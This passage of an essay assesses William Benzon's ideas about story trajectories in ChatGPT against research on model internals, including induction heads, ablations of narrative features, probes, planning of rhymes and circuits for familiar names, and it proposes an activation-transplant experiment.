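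Another reader proposed a game in which a player asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, say "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about the number. The reader believed that no number would exist when ChatGPT said "Ready" and that one would emerge only as it answered the questions. Benzon replied that what he had called a plan was "smeared" over the model's weights. That can't be quite right for a particular story. The weights may hold a general tendency to tell stories in five segments, but they are the same whichever story ChatGPT is telling, so anything that tracks the current story must be in the activations or the text.

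The reconstructed formula helps to show what they were disagreeing about. Each new token changes the probabilities of the trajectories by a rule known as Bayes' theorem:

P(z | text + new token) ∝ P(z | text) × P(new token | z, text)

In the number game, a hundred possibilities start out roughly equal and each answer eliminates some. In a ChatGPT fairy tale, one trajectory may be so probable from the first line that it looks like a decision, but it can still change. With the invented numbers above, the odds in Aurora's story are 9 to 1 against a fight, and they become 30 to 9 in favor if the word "sword" appears. Benzon's main evidence for a plan was that ChatGPT produced the same segments in session after session, but a strong habit would also produce that result.

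The most useful reply explained that when a transformer processes "Once upon a time", it computes exactly the same activations for "Once upon a" as it did before "time" was added, then adds a new set for "time". Later tokens can draw on all the earlier sets. So anything the model computes at the tenth token about where the story is going is still available at the four-hundredth, even though the model has no memory apart from the text. Another reader pointed out that training shapes the activations at each token to help predict later tokens as well as the next one, and that the result could in some cases look like a plan.

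This identifies a place where Benzon's trajectory could exist, but doesn't show that it does. He said he wasn't wedded to the word "plan". The reader who had proposed the number game concluded that everyone seemed to agree about the computations and was unsure how to interpret them.

### Copying with substitution

In the post where he dropped story grammar, Benzon also considered whether ChatGPT needs any general account of stories when it already has a story to imitate. He had been reading *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer bring information from earlier tokens to the one it is processing. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern as it went before, so after A B … A, it predicts B.

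Suppose each word is one token, and a story mentions "the dragon Vorlax" and later repeats "the dragon". At "Vorlax", a head in an earlier layer has recorded that the previous token was "dragon". When the model reaches the second "dragon", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that "Vorlax" comes next. The circuit works even if the name never occurred in the training data, because it copies the name from earlier in the story.

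The Anthropic researchers argued that these heads also account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, beyond literal copying. Benzon thought the model might produce his retellings this way, by copying the old story, substituting the new character and adjusting the rest to match. Within days he saw that his experiments might then not require a special story mechanism. That still didn't explain where a first story comes from, when the prompt is only "Tell me a story" and there is nothing to copy. He left that question to the interpretability researchers, but in March he proposed the nested probabilities, which would apply to both retellings and first stories.

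Literal copying explains some of the results well. The paragraph in which the dragon attacks is identical in Aurora's story and Harry's. But Aurora's story begins "Once upon a time, in a land", so a strict induction head should favor "land" after "Once upon a time, in a". In the robot's story, ChatGPT wrote "galaxy" instead. Literal copying also doesn't explain why the knights become spaceships. Something had to override the copying and find a counterpart, and keep finding counterparts from the same world.

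Later research makes induction heads an unlikely explanation for that part of the job. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function vector heads, whose activations encode the task that a set of examples illustrates. Adding this encoding to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt tested twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving them ten solved examples of a task followed by a new case. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average. In the models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads hurt performance about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads hurt it much more. Some function vector heads had begun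 as induction heads earlier in training, so copying may help a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 percent of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent below an ordinary model's. They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The new model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the new model averaged 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1. Replacing a story's knights with spaceships is more like these tasks than like copying.

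Induction heads still matter for other kinds of learning from a prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all of them reduced two small models to chance at predicting artificial sequences with a hierarchical structure, and badly hurt a larger one. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function vector heads mattered more for learning from examples in all three models tested. But in two of the models, disabling induction heads did more and more damage along a 4,096-token text, and eventually more than disabling function vector heads. This difference in measurement explains part of the disagreement with Anthropic's paper, which measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that this improvement depends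 more on induction heads in all but the smallest models.

The heads that researchers label induction heads don't do all the copying, either. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five of them accounted for only 60.8 percent of a model's gain from copying, and a group of heads that each had little effect alone supplied most of the rest.

None of these experiments had a model retell a story. A retelling is a long text that reuses a source, which favors induction heads, but it is also a task, which favors function vector heads. If an encoding of the task turns "land" into "galaxy", then Benzon's retellings do require a state more abstract than copying, as he conjectures. But that state might represent only "same story, with a robot" and nothing about segments.

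### The comment of December 2023

Benzon returned to induction heads in December 2023, in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a LessWrong debate. He wrote that ChatGPT's ability to tell a story reveals little about what it is doing, but that the many constraints on retelling a story give clues to the mechanism. He said there were also clues in ChatGPT's interpretation of Steven Spielberg's *Jaws* using the ideas of the critic René Girard, because a reader can check whether the film's events match the theory. Both tasks seemed to him to need the sort of pattern matching that induction heads might perform. He couldn't look "under the hood" to find out, and suggested that researchers work toward doing so.

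Three readers marked the comment as hard to parse, and Benzon added the Harry and robot stories to make it clearer, but it drew no replies. The debate above it had already raised a difficulty for him. One participant denied that induction heads exist, in the sense of heads that "induction" explains well. Another wanted a concrete measure, such as replacing a head with code that does strict induction and seeing how much of the head's contribution survives, and roughly estimated 10 to 20 percent. So even if Benzon had found induction heads at work in a retelling, he might have explained only a small part of what those heads were doing.

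Benzon is right that constraints make stories easier to compare, but they make it harder to answer the question he most wanted to ask, which is whether ChatGPT has a story trajectory of its own. A prompt that contains Aurora's story already includes all five segments of its trajectory in order, so a retelling is poor evidence on that question, though it is good evidence about how ChatGPT substitutes one thing for another. Stories written from the one-word prompt "story" are good evidence about ChatGPT's own trajectory but poor evidence about substitution.

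### Paragraphs and their vocabularies

In the March 2026 conversation with Claude, Benzon described the nested idea in terms that apply to any text. When a text moves from one paragraph to the next, he wrote, "the composition of the token distribution changes", because a new topic needs a new set of tokens. The model has to learn this at several levels, from phrases up to whole documents. Claude added that training might establish the levels in order, starting with phrases, but cited no experiment that tested this.

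Counting words in the stories can confirm that the vocabulary changes, but this change doesn't require a nested hierarchy inside the model. A model that simply favored words related to the last few sentences would also shift its vocabulary, but only after the new topic had appeared. Researchers who run a model themselves can check its next-word probabilities at the paragraph break, before the first word of the new paragraph. If the probabilities have already moved toward the next segment's vocabulary, the model is anticipating the change.

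### Can the levels be kept apart?

Ku and colleagues, who revised their paper in March 2026, share Benzon's view that behavior is evidence about what happens inside a model, and they show what makes that inference strong. In one of their examples, if a model that processes both images and text handles several objects at once using shared features, it should sometimes attach one object's color to another's shape, and do so more often when the objects have more features in common. Models make these errors at the predicted rates. Benzon proposed nested probabilities to explain stories he had already read, and he had no prediction of this kind to check.

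His middle level also fits their framework. They infer representations and processes from behavior at Marr's algorithmic level, and *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also describes that level as the place where prompting experiments and research on internals meet. But Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks make the distinction between algorithm and implementation less clear.

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds Marr's scheme useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction" when applied to LLMs, because anyone who draws a line between levels has to argue for it. Ku and colleagues, for example, list induction heads under implementation. But *three levels for large language model cognition*, a version of Angelou's argument on LessWrong, places circuits at the algorithmic level and uses implementation to mean hardware such as processors and memory.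 Claude's summary of Benzon's paper assigns induction heads to his bottom level, but a model acquires them in training, which puts them in the middle level by Benzon's definition.

Benzon can accept most of this. His argument depends only on the premise that training produces something between the architecture and the text, and its exact boundaries don't matter much. But if induction heads belong to this middle level, so does everything a model learns, from a two-head copying circuit to information about dragons. Interpretability researchers who find such circuits are then already studying the level that Benzon says is unknown, and they are doing so without a theory of stories.

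## How research on model internals can test the claims

By January 2026, Benzon had lost interest in mechanistic interpretability (MI). His January 28 post, *Why Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Phenomenology* (2026), uses "phenomenology" to mean the systematic description of what a model does. In the short introduction, he recalls that some early MI results had intrigued him, but after a while the field seemed to be doing little beyond "accumulating a mass of detail that didn't add up to much". He wrote only that introduction. Claude read about half a dozen of his papers and wrote the rest, mostly in the first person as if it were Benzon, although near the end it tells him "Your skepticism about MI is justified".

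The main comparison in *Me & Claude in a Star Trek TNG episode about Mechanistic Interpretability* (Benzon, 2026) comes from Benzon's prompt to Claude, which the post quotes. He told Claude that interpretability was like studying the stonework of medieval cathedrals to learn their design principles, and that such study would never explain "why they had those flying buttresses".

Claude agreed, but it allowed that someone studying the stones could work out how they distribute the load, which concedes much of the argument. An engineer who traced the load would find that the vault pushes the walls outward and that the buttresses carry the thrust to the ground. The engineer couldn't learn from the stones why the builders wanted such tall walls and large windows. Interpretability researchers can also disable part of a model and see what changes, while no student of cathedrals may remove a buttress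 to see whether the wall falls.

Like the olive-pitter note, Claude's text proposes a division of labor. Someone who studies behavior names a function, such as keeping everything in a story in the same kind of world, and interpretability researchers look for whatever carries it out. Claude arranges the functions on three levels, which match neither set in Benzon's 2023 paper. The lowest level contains story elements such as a princess or a dragon, the middle level contains event sequences in which a protagonist meets, confronts and resolves a threat, and the highest contains abstract patterns such as the quest. These levels are degrees of abstraction, whereas Benzon's segments are stretches of text. Inside a model, a state representing Enact should be active from when the hero reaches the dragon until the rejoicing starts, but a state representing "quest" could stay active throughout the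 story.

Claude is also careless with the evidence. It says the event sequence changes when the robot replaces Aurora, even though the robot, like Aurora, meets a threat, confronts it and resolves it. It treats ChatGPT's refusal to write a story about a colorless green idea as a sign of a coherence mechanism, but omits that ChatGPT wrote such stories the following month. It also asserts that "no amount of circuit analysis would predict or explain" Benzon's patterns, a much stronger claim than one needs to argue for a division of labor.

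### Taking out the buttresses

Nine months later, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, reported that some parts of language models matter more for narrative than for other text. They studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which range from 124 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how narrative a passage is, they averaged its ratings, from 1 to 5, on three criteria taken from the narratologist David Herman. These were agency (someone acts and experiences things), event sequencing (events have a clear order) and world building (a reader can imagine inhabiting the setting). The passages were typically about a hundred words long and came from 18 genres, including fairy tales and legal contracts. People had rated 394 of them, and language models rated 13,530 more.

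Liu and colleagues used the machine-rated passages to search for attention heads, individual neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that were more active in more narrative text. They kept those whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings. In Llama this left 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features, the last being about 0.1 percent of the features available. Then they ablated each group and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the human-rated passages. To ablate a set S of features, they subtracted its contribution from the activations x at every token except the initial marker:

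x′ = x − Σ_{j∈S} hⱼdⱼ

The weights h and directions d are the sparse autoencoder's.

If the chosen features matter especially for narrative, removing them should do the most damage on the most narrative passages. The correlation between the damage and a passage's narrative rating was 0.83 in GPT-2, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama. Removing the same number of random features gave correlations of at most 0.07. The correlations were between 0.65 and 0.84 for neurons and at most 0.27 for attention heads.

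The next experiment was about writing. Gemma and Llama answered 900 prompts, half of them asking for a story on some topic and half for an explanation of it. GPT-2 was too incoherent to take part. Two other language models rated the answers, and the ratings changed as follows when Liu and colleagues removed features:

| Features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
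| Gemma, narrative | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma, random | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama, narrative | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Llama, random | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about a rider who swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. Without the features most closely tied to agency, it instead wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience". Removing features also made more of the answers collapse into repetition, but excluding those answers changed none of the narrative-feature effects by more than 0.11. On a test of choosing the right ending for a four-sentence English story, removing the narrative features lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. On elementary science questions, removing the narrative features did no more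 harm than removing random ones, so the damage was not general.

Interpretability can detect something narrative, and these components have a causal role in it. Benzon can take some credit for the general idea, since Liu and colleagues consulted narratology before they looked. But they measured how narrative a passage is, not how its story is organized. They averaged each feature's activity over the whole passage, which discarded any record of when it was active, and a hundred words leave little room for five segments anyway. They also didn't replace any characters. Some of the features may respond to little more than style. One Gemma feature's activity had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, but an automatic description of the feature mentions only punctuation and sentence endings. Herman's categories also fit loosely, because removing the agency features hurt event sequencing more than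 removing the event features did.

### Consistency and the events ahead

Other researchers have come closer to Benzon's questions with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a label from a model's activations. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used 25 short stories, each in two versions that differ in one early passage. In one version, for instance, Mary is a vegetarian, so the story becomes inconsistent when she later orders a cheeseburger. At the critical sentence, probes on Llama and Qwen models identified the inconsistent version about 80 percent of the time. By the end of the story, the accuracy of probes on the smaller models was close to chance.

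The models were also more sensitive to events that didn't suit the setting than to behavior that didn't suit the character, a difference that human readers don't show. De Langis and colleagues suspect that the models rely on general knowledge of which things usually go together. That knowledge would be enough to place spaceships in a galaxy, but it would help less with William the Lazy, because only his own story establishes that he is lazy. When the researchers asked the models to rate each story's coherence, four of the six gave the two versions average scores less than a point apart on a seven-point scale, so someone who studied only the models' answers would have missed what the probes found.

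Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested for something like a story trajectory. Four open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories in response to "Write a long story." A GPT-6 model picked out 23,355 events and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. The researchers used probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of events that the model had not yet begun to write. For at least the next four events, the probes did better than a baseline based only on how common each label was.

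That sounds like a trajectory, but Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far, without the activations. The probes clearly beat those predictors only for the next event. For later events, the activations may contain only what a good reader could infer from the text. The results could come from a model with a story-long trajectory or from one that works out what is likely from what has already happened.

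Jung and colleagues also took the direction that their probe associated with changes between characters and added it to OLMo's activations at every token. At one strength, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. The same procedure failed on Gemma, even though the probes worked best on Gemma's activations.

### Planning a rhyme

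The best evidence that a model can settle on a word in advance comes from verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only as it neared the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

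This fits the explanation a LessWrong reader gave Benzon in 2023, that later tokens can draw on whatever the model computed at earlier ones. But the planning spans only one line, and a rhyme limits how a line can end far more than a fairy tale's form limits how the story can end. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

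The result doesn't carry over easily to other models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation both causes the model to produce a later word and shapes the preceding words to fit it. In Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they replaced the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise finds that whether a definite planning site forms depends on the model's size and architecture.

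Hanna and Ameisen also explain why successfully predicting a model's future tokens isn't enough to show that it plans. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, but producing that sequence takes no planning. A chatbot that told every hero story in the same five phases would be nearly as predictable.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Claude's text ends by discussing hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. It says that LLMs have "no correspondence mechanisms", meaning nothing that checks a statement against reality, and that circuit research would find no feature distinguishing false outputs from true ones. Lindsey and colleagues had published evidence against the strong form of this claim ten months earlier. When they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Features that promote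 this kind of reply seem to be active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. When the researchers switched on the suppressing features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport more or less at random.

The circuit responds to familiarity, which is a poor guide to truth. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the features for known answers, and suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline. Claude is right that a model can't check its answers against the world using only its parameters. But Haiku could distinguish risky questions from safer ones to some extent, and this ability came at least partly from fine-tuning, since without the assistant format Haiku completed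 "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

### Feathers and electric fish

Benzon's view that studying a model's internals isn't enough has independent support. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) borrow an argument about neuroscience from John Krakauer and colleagues (2017), who doubted that anyone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists.

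Another of their examples supports Benzon's case better than the cathedral does. Weakly electric fish locate objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had mapped how these fish respond to interference by applying signals to the whole body. After observing how the fish catch prey, they realized that whole-body signals were mainly communication, while prey produced signals that reached only a small area. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed because they used the wrong stimulus. Benzon could fairly argue that studying storytelling with hundred-word passages has the same problem.

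The rhyme study is an example of the opposite. A couplet reads the same whether the model planned or improvised it, and the researchers learned that their expectation was wrong only by examining the activations.

Friedman and Duede also want behavioral evidence, in their case to learn whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and when people should trust or deploy them. They argue that a probe can't easily distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes, because the difference shows only when the stakes or the evidence change. They would answer many of their questions by observing models in varied conversations, without examining the internals, whereas Benzon wants to use behavior to guide a search for mechanisms. They also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false, and Benzon's retellings are not a severe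 test of his claim about trajectories.

One of their examples concerns narrative. Duede and other colleagues had found that chatbots' hallucinated answers tend to be more story-like than their accurate ones, so a story-like answer may deserve extra checking. The ablations by Liu and colleagues give this mixed support. Removing narrative features raised scores on a test of resisting common misconceptions by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama, compared with random removal. On two other tests of unsupported content, Gemma did worse on one, and there were no other significant differences.

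### A worked test

For example, researchers could test Benzon's conjecture directly on an open-weight model, such as the OLMo that Jung and colleagues steered. They would ask it for several hundred retellings of Aurora's story that replace Aurora with Prince Harry, several hundred that replace her with XP-708-DQ, and several hundred that keep her, with the prompts otherwise worded the same. They would also collect hero stories written from scratch, for which no prompt supplies the segments. Readers who don't know the hypothesis would then mark where each segment begins.

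The researchers then train a probe to identify the current segment. The Celebrate segment nearly always comes last, so a probe could score well by tracking only paragraph position. It could also score well by detecting words about crowds and joy, which are common in celebrations. To control for both, the researchers train the probe on fairy tales, test it on science fiction, include stories told out of order, and compare it with predictors that receive only the position or only the text so far. The paragraph break is again the most useful place to test the probe.

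The last step is a transplant. The model reads Harry's story up to the break after the dragon's attack, and the researchers shift its activations at that one token toward those from the same point in the robot's story:

x_new = x_Harry + α(x_robot − x_Harry)

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α at 1 the robot's activations completely replace Harry's. The model then continues the story from text that still describes a prince, a kingdom and a dragon. Replacing the activations at every earlier token and layer would prove nothing, since it would amount to giving the model the robot's story to read. As controls, the researchers transplant activations from another story about Harry, which should change little, and from a news report about spacecraft, which might introduce the vocabulary without the plot. They can also move activations from the start of Celebrate to the start of Plan within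 a single story, and disable the induction heads during retellings.

| Test | Result favoring Benzon | Result favoring copying |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the segment | It beats position and text, even in an unfamiliar kind of world. | It does no better than they do. |
| Robot's activations into Harry's story | The journey, the lair and the ending all move into space, in the usual order. | A few words change, and the story returns to the kingdom. |
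| Celebrate's activations into Plan | The story skips to the rejoicing. | Harry sets out for the lair as before. |
| Induction heads disabled | Retellings keep their segments and their consistent worlds. | Retellings lose the order of events. |

A return to the kingdom after a small push is ambiguous, because Benzon's account of attractors predicts that too. The researchers would therefore raise α, the strength of the push, in steps. If the story stays a fairy tale up to some point and then moves into space as a whole, that would fit Benzon's account, in which a story behaves like a marble pushed from one valley into another. A gradual mixture, with a few spaceships among the castles, would count against it.

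Even if the transplant changed the story's whole world, the change could come from the model's encoding of the retelling task, so the researchers would repeat the transplant in the stories written from scratch. A transplant that had no effect would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong token. In the poem that Lindsey and colleagues tested word by word, steering toward a different rhyme worked only at the line break.
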